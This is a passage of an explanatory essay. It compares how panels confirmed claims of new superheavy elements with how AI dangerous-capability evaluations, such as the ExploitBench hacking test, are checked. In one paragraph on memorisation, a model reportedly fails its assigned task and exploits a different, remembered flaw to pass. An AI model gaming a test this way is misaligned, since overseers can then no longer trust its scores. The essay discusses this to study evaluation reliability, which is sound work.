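# Independent confirmation of new chemical elements and of AI capability evaluations

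## How new elements are claimed and how AI capabilities are tested

A scientific result is independently confirmed when someone other than the first claimant obtains it again, using a method that could have shown the first claimant to be wrong. Nuclear physicists have long argued over how much independent confirmation a new chemical element needs, because they make such elements a few atoms at a time and only a handful of laboratories can do the work. AI companies test their own models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and publish the results. A similar argument has now begun in AI over whether such results should count before someone other than the developer has confirmed them.

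Since the 1980s, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and its counterpart for physics (IUPAP) have appointed joint panels to decide whether a claimed element exists and who found it, and the panels' decisions form a body of precedent. The panels preferred independent confirmation but did not always require it. They waived it when the data were redundant and tied to known nuclei, and otherwise waited for confirmation.

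AI developers have so far often acted before their results were independently confirmed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. The finding came from an internal evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company tightened its security in response. That seems reasonable, because a safeguard against a dangerous model probably can't wait years for a second laboratory, as the name of a new element can. The harder case is when a developer tests its own model, finds it below the danger threshold and releases it.

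### Making a superheavy nucleus

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus, called its atomic number, alone determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and each such variety is called an isotope. The number in an isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons. Lead-208, for example, has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. In *On the discovery of new elements*, Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2018) call elements from number 104 upward "superheavy". Nobody has found these elements in nature, so physicists have to make them by fusing two lighter nuclei whose protons add up to the required number.

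Physicists make copernicium, element 112, by using an accelerator to fire zinc nuclei, which have 30 protons each, at a thin layer of lead, whose nuclei have 82. The nuclei nearly always miss, graze each other and fly apart, or merge and immediately split. Very rarely, they fuse into a hot nucleus with 112 protons, which cools by emitting a neutron and becomes copernicium-277. Physicists call this method "cold fusion" because the merged nucleus has unusually little surplus energy (the term is unrelated to the tabletop energy claims of 1989). They used it with lead or bismuth targets to make elements 107 to 113. For elements 114 to 118, they used "hot fusion", in which a beam of calcium-48 strikes a heavy radioactive metal such as plutonium or californium.

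The new nucleus recoils out of the target in the same direction as the beam, along with far more beam particles and fragments of other reactions. A separator uses electric and magnetic fields to bend these products along different paths, and lets few of the unwanted ones through. Those that get through embed in a silicon detector, which records where each one lands. When an embedded nucleus later decays, the detector records the time, energy and position of the decay. Physicists can then match the decay to the nucleus that landed in the same place a moment earlier. Laboratories developed this combination of separator and detector at the end of the 1970s. It works well for these nuclei because most of those between elements 104 and 113 last between a tenth of a millisecond and a hundred seconds.

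How many atoms to expect depends on the cross-section, which expresses the probability of a reaction as an area. It is the size of the bullseye that each target nucleus would present if every beam particle striking it produced the wanted reaction. For the heaviest elements a convenient unit is the picobarn, or 10⁻³⁶ square centimetres. The expected number of detected atoms is

N = σ × n × I × t × ε

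where σ is the cross-section, n the number of target nuclei per square centimetre, I the number of beam particles per second, t the running time and ε the fraction of new nuclei that reach the detector and register there. Suppose, in round figures of a realistic order, that n is 1.5 × 10¹⁸, I is 3 × 10¹² and ε is one half. A cross-section of one picobarn then yields about one atom in five days. At a tenth of a picobarn the wait is seven weeks per atom, and five months of beam time yield three.

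By Poisson statistics, a run that should produce three atoms on average will produce none about one time in twenty, and a run that should produce one on average will produce none more than a third of the time. So a second laboratory that finds no atoms of a new element has not refuted the first unless it has run long enough to make that result unlikely if the claim were true.

Scarcity is only one source of error. Sigurd Hofmann, a physicist at the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt who chaired the unions' most recent review of the criteria, lists others in *Criteria for New Element Discovery* (2019), including impurities in the beam or the target, poor detector resolution, electronic disturbances and a high background from other reactions. He adds that people in laboratories have manipulated data more than once.

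### From a decay chain to an atomic number

The detector does not register an atomic number. It registers energies, times and places, and the physicist has to infer the element from those.

Most superheavy nuclei decay by emitting an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. Each alpha decay therefore lowers the atomic number by two and the total count of protons and neutrons by four. The product usually decays in turn, and the whole sequence from one original nucleus is its decay chain. For copernicium-277 the chain runs, with atomic numbers in brackets:

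copernicium-277 (112) → darmstadtium-273 (110) → hassium-269 (108) → seaborgium-265 (106) → rutherfordium-261 (104) → nobelium-257 (102)

Physicists had made rutherfordium-261 and nobelium-257 by other reactions long before anyone claimed element 112, and they knew roughly how long each one lives and how energetic its alpha particles are. A detector might record a string of decays in one spot, the fifth with the energy and delay characteristic of rutherfordium-261. Four alpha particles came before it, so the parent's atomic number is 104 + (4 × 2) = 112 and its mass number is 261 + (4 × 4) = 277. Rutherfordium-261 is the known descendant from which physicists count backwards. If the sixth decay also fits nobelium-257, the two identifications have to agree, and a mistake in either would probably show.

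The inference fails if the detector missed a decay, since the count is then two protons short, or if the team misidentified the known descendant. Hofmann insists that there be no other nucleus with similar properties that the team could have mistaken for the known one. If this condition holds and the team used an established reaction and method, he thinks a single chain could be enough. The first isotopes of elements 107 to 113 gained acceptance through this kind of reasoning.

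Hot fusion produced nuclei that were richer in neutrons, and their decay chains passed through previously unseen isotopes without reaching any known nucleus. A team could count every decay in a chain correctly and still not know which nucleus it had started from. Hofmann holds that a first experiment in such regions can rarely give a fully secure identification. Several measurements, with different reactions and often in different laboratories, have to fit together. The Transfermium Working Group, which wrote the original criteria in 1991, had already coined the term "discovery profile" for the resulting record.

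### The parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, is a good example because two rival companies reported results on it within days of each other in September 2026. It uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. The benchmark divides this task into 16 steps, called flags. The early flags require only that the model reach the faulty code or crash the program. The last requires arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any instructions the attacker chooses. Automatic checkers verify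 every flag and rerun the exploit under shuffled memory layouts, so a hard-coded address that happens to work once gets no credit.

A model's performance depends a good deal on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to draw out its best performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that staff switched the safeguards off, allowed 300 turns per attempt and made five attempts at each flaw in each of two conditions. In the first condition, the model worked until it stopped. In the second, whenever it stopped early, the software inserted a message urging it to keep trying. This message was the only difference between the conditions, and the average rose from 11.80 flags without it to 12.61 with it. Across both conditions, 222 of the 410 attempts ended in a full exploit.

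OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 100% on the same benchmark. This doesn't show that Astra is nearly twice as good as Mythos, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts reached arbitrary code execution, whereas Anthropic's figure of 222 counts single attempts. If every flaw were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 54% of attempts would succeed at least once in five tries about 98% of the time. The flaws are surely not equally hard, so Mythos would score lower than 98% under OpenAI's rule, but the difference in scoring could still explain most of the apparent gap. Anthropic also reports the percentage of flags captured, which it calculates from three attempts per flaw rather than OpenAI's five.

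Refusals also complicate scoring, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may appear less capable than it is. On one biology quiz, Astra scored 63% before any adjustment for refusals and 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a success. The company's warning threshold was 80%.

A threshold is the capability level at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra meets this threshold. Anthropic's upper tier requires fully autonomous cyber operations with novel offensive methods. The company placed Mythos 5.1 below that tier because its staff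 had not yet seen anything novel from it, but judged it closer than earlier models.

Neither definition includes a score, so people at the company decide by looking at the test scores and expert impressions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this step. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he discusses the biology tests of a later Anthropic model and agrees with the company that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but asks what number would have crossed it. Without an answer, an outsider could reproduce every score exactly and still be unable to check the company's decision.

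The developer publishes the scores and the verdict with the model in a system card, a report that can run to 200 pages. Companies sometimes amend these reports. For example, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its figures on a set of health questions because someone had configured the test wrongly.

### What outsiders lack

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September card. OpenAI also did much of its own testing, with some help from outside firms such as Irregular, which examined Astra's hacking ability. Developers test their own models because they have them months before anyone else and their staff know how to get the best performance from them.

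Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has filters for risky requests. When a filter flags a request as dangerous cyber work, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic's own cyber tests triggered the filters throughout, so a competent outsider who tried to check the result with a public account would in effect measure Opus 4.8, and might report in good faith that the company had exaggerated. Only vetted individuals and organisations can use Mythos directly. By November, organisations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access, but the tested version had then been out for ten weeks and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was announcing the next one.

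The test items may also be unavailable to outsiders, though here there is a good reason for secrecy. Public tasks end up in training data, and a model can then pass by remembering them. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw published the following year, and used that instead. The company therefore built a private version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. This result is much better evidence than the 100% score, but outsiders can't reproduce it without the private tasks.

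OpenAI could report that the model had used one flaw in place of another because its staff had the logs, the step-by-step record of what the model did. The score alone would not have shown this. Logs also matter when the grader is an AI. On ExploitGym, a larger hacking test of 869 flaws, Anthropic had a model check whether each successful break-in used the intended flaw, and the same model had carried out the break-ins.

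Repeating an AI evaluation can also take a lot of running time. Anthropic allowed up to six hours per flaw on ExploitGym, so one pass through the full set at that limit could take more than 5,000 hours. An outsider who can run only a tenth of that will tend to get lower scores, and low scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound, since better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability. A working exploit proves that the model can write one, but a failure may only show that the testers stopped too soon, much as a search for a new element may detect nothing because the beam was stopped too soon.

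Materials for making new elements can be scarce. To make element 117, the laboratory at Dubna in Russia needed berkelium-249, which has a half-life of 327 days and had to be produced and purified by chemists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But a rival laboratory that obtains a target and a beam can look for the element without the discoverer's permission. An AI developer, however, controls where its model runs unless it publishes the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

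### Repetition, confirmation and review

People use "independently verified" loosely for three activities that protect against different mistakes.

Repetition means running the same test again with the same method and material. It provides more atoms in physics and more attempts in AI, which guards against chance results but does not remove an error built into the method. OpenAI found such an error in SEC-bench Pro, another public hacking test, whose automatic grader could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used. Rerunning the published benchmark would have reproduced the error along with the score. OpenAI had a second AI agent audit each solution and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

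Confirmation means obtaining the result again in a way that could expose the first team's errors, preferably with another team and another method. A second laboratory with its own separator will not share the first one's electronic faults. A different combination of beam and target that leads into the same decay chain tests the identification. Hofmann records that the laboratories claiming elements 110 to 118 later repeated most of the experiments, that other centres independently repeated many of them, and that most of the results were confirmed. OpenAI's private set of fresh flaws partly meets this definition, since it could have revealed that Astra was merely relying on memorisation. However, the team was the same and would have carried over any bias in how it ran the model or interpreted the results.

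In a review, outside experts judge evidence that someone else produced. The unions' panels did only this. Their members, none of whom came from a laboratory with a claim at stake, read the published data and ran no experiments. Reviewers can catch faulty inferences and inconsistent numbers, but they depend on the data being honest and complete. The Centre for AI Security and Safety in Norway reviewed AI documents in a similar way. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with those of OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but does not test the models.

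Real cases can mix the three. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far the model could automate AI research. METR relied mainly on a review of what Anthropic supplied, which was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days and ran three tests of its own. METR concluded, in agreement with Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a footnote, it added that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

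## The 1991 criteria and the rulings on elements 101 to 109

### How Berkeley and Dubna came to dispute elements 104 and 105

For nearly two decades, Glenn Seaborg, Albert Ghiorso and their colleagues at Berkeley, California, made almost all the new elements. According to *The Search for Superheavy Elements* (Kragh, 2017), they met their first rivals in 1957, when Swedish, American and British physicists working in Stockholm announced element 102 and proposed the name nobelium. The Berkeley group repeated the experiment with a much stronger beam and nearly the same target material, but saw nothing it could distinguish from background. In 1958 it announced its own discovery of element 102, giving one isotope a half-life of about three seconds. A few years later, a Soviet team at Dubna made the same isotope by other reactions and measured a half-life of about fifty seconds.

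The panel that eventually judged these claims concluded in its report, *Discovery of the transfermium elements* (Wilkinson, Wapstra and colleagues, 1993), that the Stockholm team had almost certainly not seen element 102 and that the Berkeley team had probably misread its signal. The Berkeley team had found fermium-250 nuclei on a second foil and inferred that they were thrown there when element 102 emitted alpha particles. Nobody knew in 1958 that fermium-250 has a short-lived excited state whose decay can also throw the nucleus onto the foil.

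The dispute over element 104 lasted much longer. In 1964 the Dubna team fired neon at plutonium and caught the products on a moving nickel belt, which carried them past glass plates. The plates recorded tracks from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck, and the positions of the tracks along the belt gave the half-life. The team assigned one activity, with a half-life of 0.3 seconds, to the isotope of element 104 with mass number 260. But fission fragments usually reveal little about the atomic number of the nucleus that split, so the team had to argue from how the yield varied with beam energy and from other combinations of beam and target that did not produce the signal.

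In 1969 Berkeley fired carbon at californium and detected an alpha emitter that decayed to the known isotope nobelium-253. It also searched for the 0.3-second activity using another reaction and did not find it. Dubna's physicists replied that Berkeley's results were unreliable because they had seen several of the same alpha energies when they bombarded lead with carbon. Berkeley then ran the lead experiment in its own apparatus and accounted for the stray alpha lines.

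The two teams used more similar methods for element 105. Dubna reported alpha particles in 1968, which later work did not confirm, and a fission activity in February 1970. In April 1970 Berkeley submitted evidence of an alpha emitter that decayed to a known isotope of element 103. In June Dubna submitted its own measurement of what proved to be the same alpha emitter, using a target with a hundredth as much lead as before.

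By this time each laboratory was testing the other's claims, but with its own equipment. Berkeley treated its failure to detect Dubna's signals as grounds for claiming elements 104 and 105. By custom a discoverer proposes the name, so Dubna called the two elements kurchatovium and nielsbohrium, while Berkeley called them rutherfordium and hahnium.

In 1974 IUPAC, with IUPAP's collaboration, appointed nine experts to consider the priority claims and to urge the two laboratories to exchange representatives and repeat the experiments in their presence. Three of the experts came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and three, including the chairman, from other countries. Repeating the experiments in front of a rival would have been a stronger check than repeating them alone, since the visitors could have inspected the target, the detector and the background for themselves. No such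 repetition took place. Wapstra (1991) reports in *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* that some members exchanged letters, but the group never met or issued a report. Yuri Oganessian and Ivo Zvara of Dubna later wrote that their laboratory had suggested the idea, and that the scientific community knew "next to nothing" about the episode. Their account appears in *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (1993), by Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, a collection of replies from the laboratories.

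### The Transfermium Working Group

IUPAP's executive council proposed a fresh start in 1985, and by 1987 IUPAP and IUPAC had chosen the nine members of the Transfermium Working Group (TWG), named for the elements beyond fermium, number 100. IUPAP nominated seven members and IUPAC two. They came from Britain, France, Canada, Poland, Japan, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. The unions chose no one from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany, whose laboratory at Darmstadt had by then claimed elements 107 to 109. Kragh describes the exclusion as a deliberate attempt to keep the group free of national bias. Denys Wilkinson, a British nuclear physicist, chaired the group.

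In the first of its two phases of work, the TWG wrote criteria in close consultation with the laboratories. It spent several days at each, visiting Darmstadt in December 1988, Berkeley in June 1989 and Dubna in February 1990. It divided its time about equally between private meetings and sessions with the local scientists. The members tested draft criteria on old cases in which nobody disputed priority. They found it especially instructive to look at nuclei that researchers had at first misidentified. The laboratories commented on the draft and essentially agreed with it.

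In the second phase the TWG applied the criteria without the laboratories' involvement, except to send them factual questions. It did not discuss its assessments with them. The laboratories could therefore argue about the rules before they knew how the TWG would use them. This probably made the rules easier to accept, but it did less to make the verdicts acceptable.

### What the TWG counted as a discovery

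Wapstra, one of the panel's two secretaries, prepared the criteria for publication. Under the TWG's definition, discovering an element means showing by experiment, beyond reasonable doubt, that a nucleus exists with an atomic number nobody has identified before and a lifetime of at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The TWG chose that lifetime as a reasonable estimate of how long a nucleus takes to acquire its outer electrons. Those electrons give an element its chemistry, and the panel doubted that it made sense to speak of an element without them.

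The definition does not require a team to establish the exact atomic number, only to show that it differs from all those already known. A team can also get the mass number wrong and still receive credit, as long as the mistake does not cast doubt on the atomic number. This allowance later mattered a great deal for element 104.

An experiment must record properties distinctive enough to pick out the new nucleus, which the TWG called characterisation properties, and properties that show the nucleus belongs to a new element, which it called assignment properties. A half-life or an alpha energy characterises a nucleus well but seldom reveals its atomic number. X-rays of the right energy reveal it because each element emits its own pattern. A decay chain can also reveal it, but only if the chain reaches a known descendant and the link between parent and descendant is secure. The TWG wanted evidence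 of that link from the timing of the decays, their relative numbers or their positions in the detector, and preferably from all three.

The unions had asked for criteria that "must be satisfied", a phrase that appears in the title of the 1991 report. The TWG declined to supply them. It could think of hardly any property apart from the X-ray spectrum that was sufficient by itself, and the useful combinations of other properties varied from case to case. It thought a fixed code would put research in a "strait jacket", and that the only realistic way to judge whether the evidence sufficed was for informed and neutral physicists and chemists to study it and consult experts. Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* reported that the unions' later revision has no checklist either.

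The TWG was just as reluctant to name a single discoverer every time, writing that "an absolute priority would often equate to an absolute injustice." One paper might detect a new element without proving it, a second team might then publish a complete proof, and a third laboratory might later supply the evidence missing from the first paper. The TWG saw no general rule for dividing the credit. It proposed instead to write a discovery profile for each element, going through the papers in order and weighing what each had added.

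### The passage on confirmation

In Section II.2 of the criteria, on confirmation, the TWG first admits that "reasonable doubt" is a vague term. Experts had sometimes felt no doubt about reports that proved to be wrong. In one case they had raised doubts that nobody could call unreasonable at the time but that turned out to rest on accidental circumstances. For these reasons, the TWG noted, people often think it best to assign priority only after later work has confirmed a result.

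The TWG said that repeating the same procedure with the same material is generally not enough, because this carries "too high a probability of repetition of the same unsuspected error", although it granted that such a repetition has some value. In the case of element 102, a laboratory that copied Berkeley's 1958 experiment exactly, firing carbon at the same curium, would presumably have made the same excited fermium and measured the same three-second half-life. The Dubna team exposed the discrepancy by using other reactions, which produced much less of the excited fermium.

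The TWG attached "considerable importance" to reproducibility. It would have liked to propose that the unions recognise no element until someone had reproduced the data, preferably in another laboratory and by a different technique. It wrote that it could not, because detecting even one atom might take immense labour and time, so a rigid demand seemed unreasonable. It would waive the requirement only if repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden and the data left no reasonable doubt, for instance because they were of the highest quality and had a high degree of internal redundancy.

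The 1991 criteria did not make independent confirmation an absolute requirement. The wording is a little inconsistent, since the TWG first says that it cannot demand confirmation, then soon afterwards calls it "this requirement" and explains when it would waive it. The most natural reading is that a panel should normally wait for confirmation but may go ahead without it when both conditions hold.

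The waiver and the definition of discovery both require data beyond reasonable doubt, but the waiver also requires that confirmation be burdensome. A claim with convincing data may therefore still have to wait if another laboratory could check it without much trouble. Difficulty does not excuse weak data, so a team that spends five months of beam time on one ambiguous chain has not met the standard, however expensive a second run would be.

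The word "preferably" shows that the TWG wanted another laboratory and another technique but did not require either. A team that reached the same nucleus by a new reaction might satisfy it. The TWG set no minimum number of atoms and did not say how much beam time would be too much to ask. Later panels had to settle such questions themselves when they assessed elements 110 to 116.

### The rulings

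The TWG finished its work in 1991, and IUPAC's journal, *Pure and Applied Chemistry*, published the full report in 1993. The group described each important paper, compared it with later knowledge and judged how far it had advanced the case for discovery. It allowed for the looser standards of earlier decades and dated each paper by the day the journal's editors received it.

| Element | Credit | Evidence on which the TWG relied |
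|---|---|---|
| 101, mendelevium | Berkeley | Chemical separation in 1955; a decay to a known fermium isotope in 1958 |
| 102, nobelium | Dubna | Two papers published in 1966 |
| 103, lawrencium | Berkeley and Dubna | Work at both laboratories from 1961 to 1971 |
| 104, rutherfordium | Berkeley and Dubna | Dubna's chemistry and Berkeley's alpha decays, 1969 to 1970 |
| 105, dubnium | Berkeley and Dubna | Alpha decays that both teams reported in 1970 |
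| 106, seaborgium | Berkeley and Livermore | Decays through two known descendants, 1974 |
| 107, bohrium | Darmstadt | Six decay chains, 1981 |
| 108, hassium | Mainly Darmstadt | Three decay chains, 1984; Dubna's simultaneous work on descendants |
| 109, meitnerium | Darmstadt | One decay chain, 1982 |

The last few cases were decided largely by whether an experiment had recorded a signal from the claimed element itself. Without one, the TWG was not inclined to accept the experiment as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers at Dubna had looked for elements 107 and 108 mainly through their descendants, and had argued from the reaction that nothing else could have produced them. The TWG thought they had quite probably made both elements, but found the inference suggestive but not compelling. Darmstadt's detector had recorded the decay of the element itself as well as the decays that followed.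 The TWG added that if it had been assigning credit for progress in the field as a whole, Dubna would have deserved a very large share for inventing the cold-fusion method that Darmstadt used. It rejected all the claims it had seen to elements beyond 109.

The TWG based Dubna's half-share of the credit for element 104 on chemical experiments by Zvara and colleagues, not on Dubna's 1964 physics. The 1964 work had reported fission with a half-life of 0.3 seconds, but physicists now generally accept that no isotope of element 104 undergoes fission with that half-life. In the chemical experiments, the team turned the reaction products into chlorides and blew them through a long heated tube. Chemists expected the chloride of element 104 to be volatile, like that of hafnium, and the chlorides of the elements just before it to stick to the walls. At 300 °C and above, something passed through the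 tube and underwent fission at the far end. The team recorded more than sixty such events in their second series. When they replaced part of the tube with potassium chloride, which binds hafnium-like molecules, the fissions stopped.

Zvara's team thought it was working with the 0.3-second isotope and had expressly ruled out a half-life of 3.7 seconds. The TWG was convinced that the events came from rutherfordium-259, which has a half-life of about three seconds. With a statistician's help, it refitted the timing data in the later paper and obtained a best value of 2.1 seconds, with a margin of error that easily included the accepted figure. The TWG considered the half-life irrelevant anyway, because the volatility had identified the element.

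For element 105, the TWG found the two teams' alpha measurements equally convincing and made at nearly the same time, so it divided the credit again. In both cases a third laboratory, Oak Ridge, later came close to the ideal described in section II.2 by measuring the X-rays that accompany the alpha decays. It recorded 13 events for element 104 and 151 for element 105, and the X-ray energies matched the expected decay products. The TWG called the X-ray criterion incontrovertible but gave Oak Ridge no share in the discoveries because it considered them already established.

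### Element 109 and the single atom

In 1982 the Darmstadt team bombarded bismuth with iron and found one decay chain that it could attribute to element 109. The nucleus emitted an alpha particle and became bohrium-262. Another alpha decay followed, and the chain ended in a fission. All the signals came from the same spot in the detector, and the fission was the only one in the experiment. From the speed and energy of the arriving nucleus, the team estimated a mass number of 264, give or take 13, against an expected 266. Only three events in the run had a mass above 250, and only five had an alpha energy and a delay in the range expected for element 109. This was the only event in both groups.

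Wilkinson and colleagues called the result "convincing, even though originally only one event was observed". The case shows internal redundancy in practice, since the position, mass, energy, timing and known descendant all had to agree by accident if the claim was false. The one weak point was the known descendant, which the same laboratory had first reported only the year before, so an error in that work could have carried over.

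By the time the TWG ruled on element 109, it had more evidence than a single atom. Darmstadt had repeated the experiment and found two more events. Dubna had run the same reaction, chemically separated the products and found seven alpha decays with the energy of californium-246, a remote descendant of element 109, along with one fission. The TWG accepted this as confirmation. It never said that it was applying the waiver to element 109, and it had little need to, because most of these discoveries were old enough that somebody had usually checked them. For element 107, however, the later supporting experiments that the TWG cited also came from Darmstadt.

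### The laboratories' replies

IUPAC invited the three laboratories to respond and printed their letters after the report. Darmstadt accepted the conclusions with one reservation. It believed that it alone had discovered element 108, because daughter products by themselves could not identify a new element. It acknowledged that Dubna's results might become conclusive when combined with Darmstadt's. Dubna thought the panel had undervalued some of its papers on elements 103 to 105, but felt bound to respect the decision because it had agreed to cooperate.

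Berkeley objected to the report. Ghiorso and Seaborg wrote that it was "riddled with errors of omission and commission", that physicists outnumbered chemists on the panel, and that the panel had needlessly reopened elements 101 to 103. They agreed with the ruling on element 106 and thought the treatment of element 103 was the best part of the report. Their most serious complaint concerned element 104. They argued that Dubna had reported half-lives of 0.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds, 80 milliseconds and finally 28 milliseconds for its isotope, and had turned to Zvara's chemistry only after the original claim failed. The TWG had then defended the chemistry using an unpublished document from Zvara and calculations that one of its own members had made with him. Berkeley thought it unfair to credit a team in 1991 with a conclusion that the team had not drawn at the time.

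This objection has some force on the question of priority, because the Dubna chemists had excluded the half-life on which their claim later depended. It is weaker on whether they had made element 104, since the panel had said from the start that a wrong mass number need not invalidate a discovery. Ghiorso and Seaborg also wrote that Berkeley had never benefited from such a re-evaluation, which is not quite right. When the TWG considered element 103, it answered one of Dubna's criticisms by recalibrating Berkeley's 1961 alpha spectrum with modern values, and the correction helped Berkeley. Their charge that the panel neglected chemistry also fits poorly with element 104, where Dubna received its share of the credit because of a chemical experiment.

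The disagreement over element 105 was partly about which dates to use. Berkeley said that Dubna's alpha measurement had followed its own by a year. The editors had received the two papers on 17 April and 15 June 1970, less than nine weeks apart.

The former members of the TWG answered in May 1993. They wrote that they had invited all three laboratories to add to their list of publications, and that none of the material Berkeley accused them of overlooking would have changed a verdict. They conceded six misprints, declined to discuss the scientific criticisms one by one and changed none of their conclusions. In *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111*, Greenwood (1997), one of the panel's chemists, still wrote of "distressingly persistent disagreements concerning priority". That year IUPAC published a list of agreed names, which Hofmann and colleagues reproduce. Element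 104 has the name Berkeley had proposed, rutherfordium, and element 105 is dubnium, after Dubna.

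## Elements 110, 111, 112, 114 and 116: when the panel waited for confirmation

When IUPAC published its agreed names in 1997, Sigurd Hofmann's team at the GSI laboratory in Darmstadt had already claimed three more elements, publishing papers on 110 and 111 in 1995 and on 112 in 1996. The unions wrote to the laboratories in May 1998 to ask for their evidence, and early in 1999 four experts from the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada began work as the first Joint Working Party (JWP). Berkeley, in the United States, had a rival claim to element 110, so the unions had evidently dropped their rule against members from countries with a claim at stake.

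The JWP wrote no new criteria. In its first report, it reprinted the TWG's passage on confirmation and italicized the waiver. Its members also reread the TWG's profiles of elements 107, 108 and 109, where the claims were based on very few atoms. They noted that each claim had later been confirmed, involved a decay chain that reached known descendants, or was supported by results from other combinations of beam and target.

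### Element 110: four chains from one laboratory

GSI had fired nickel-62 at lead-208 and recorded four decay chains that began with an isotope of element 110. In the first chain, the second and third alpha particles had the energies and delays known from earlier studies of hassium-265 and seaborgium-261. The last two chains continued to rutherfordium-257 and nobelium-253 and matched those nuclei as well. If GSI was wrong about the parent's atomic number, it must also have mistaken four successive nuclei for others with the same energies and lifetimes.

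Although no other laboratory had reproduced these chains, Karol, Nakahara and colleagues ruled in *On the discovery of the elements 110–112* (2001) that GSI had discovered element 110. They were also impressed by a second GSI experiment, which used nickel-64 and produced nine chains of a heavier isotope, and they judged the other claims against it.

Berkeley's claim to element 110 rested on a single decay chain, seen after the team bombarded bismuth with cobalt. An electronic failure had forced the team to use a detector that could not record decays for a fraction of a millisecond, and the team had to assume that hassium-263, whose half-life was unknown, had decayed during that gap. It could not get more beam time to repeat the experiment, and the panel made no allowance for this. The panel thought that Berkeley might well have made the element, but that the data were neither good enough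 nor redundant enough.

GSI later could not reconstruct one of its four chains from the original data. In 2003 the panel looked again and still found the other three persuasive.

### Element 111: three chains, then six

GSI made element 111 with the same equipment, by firing nickel-64 at bismuth-209. It found three chains, which it assigned to this sequence:

roentgenium-272 (111) → meitnerium-268 (109) → bohrium-264 (107) → dubnium-260 (105) → lawrencium-256 (103)

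Physicists already knew dubnium-260 and lawrencium-256, but nobody had seen the first three nuclei before. Chains 2 and 3 agreed on the alpha energy of bohrium-264, and chains 1 and 3 agreed on that of meitnerium-268. This agreement made it likely that the same nuclei had appeared more than once, but it could not show which elements they were, because nobody had measured either isotope before.

The panel therefore closely examined the last decays in each chain. In chain 1, two of the four alpha particles had left too little energy information to be useful. Chain 2 was the best of the three because its dubnium-260 had the right energy and lifetime, but GSI had not clearly seen the lawrencium-256 that should have followed. Karol and colleagues wrote that an unambiguous observation of lawrencium at this point would have secured the discovery.

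Chain 3 ended in an alpha particle with the energy of lawrencium-256, but the alpha energy of its dubnium did not match that in chain 2. The lawrencium took 66 seconds to decay, against a known mean lifetime of 35 seconds. A nucleus with that mean lifetime survives for at least 66 seconds about 15% of the time, so the delay was no reason to reject the chain, but it did little to support it.

GSI could explain most of the mismatches with isomers, nuclei in long-lived excited states with their own decay energies and lifetimes. Isomers are common among heavy nuclei, so this explanation was plausible. However, GSI needed two isomers of meitnerium-268, two of bohrium-264 and possibly two of dubnium-260, and every extra isomer makes it easier to fit a stray decay into the chain. The panel called the data high in quality but too thin, and asked for "confirmation by further results". It did not require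 the results to come from another laboratory.

GSI ran the same reaction again and found three more chains. Three of the six now passed through both dubnium-260 and lawrencium-256, with properties that matched those already known for these isotopes. Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2003) accepted the claim in *On the claims for discovery of elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116* and identified the three matching chains as the third, fourth and sixth. If this numbering follows the order of discovery, the third is the chain whose late lawrencium decay had seemed unconvincing two years earlier. The measurement was the same, but the panel could now compare it with two others like it.

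A second laboratory would normally show that the signal was not a fluke and give someone else a chance to expose a mistaken identification. GSI's second run showed that the signal was not a fluke. The known descendants provided much of the check on identification, because physicists had already measured dubnium-260 and lawrencium-256 in experiments unrelated to element 111. Neither the second run nor the known descendants could protect against a fault in how GSI recorded or analysed its data.

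Karol and colleagues said openly that the panel had accepted elements 110 and 111 "despite lack of independent confirmation of the isotopes observed", mainly because the chains contained known nuclei. Where a claim lacked such a cross-check, they thought it prudent to wait for independent confirmation. The TWG had allowed independent confirmation to be waived only if repeating the experiments would be an unreasonable burden, but the panel did not make that argument. It would have been hard to make for element 111, since GSI had just repeated its own experiment.

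### Element 112: two weak chains and a rival route

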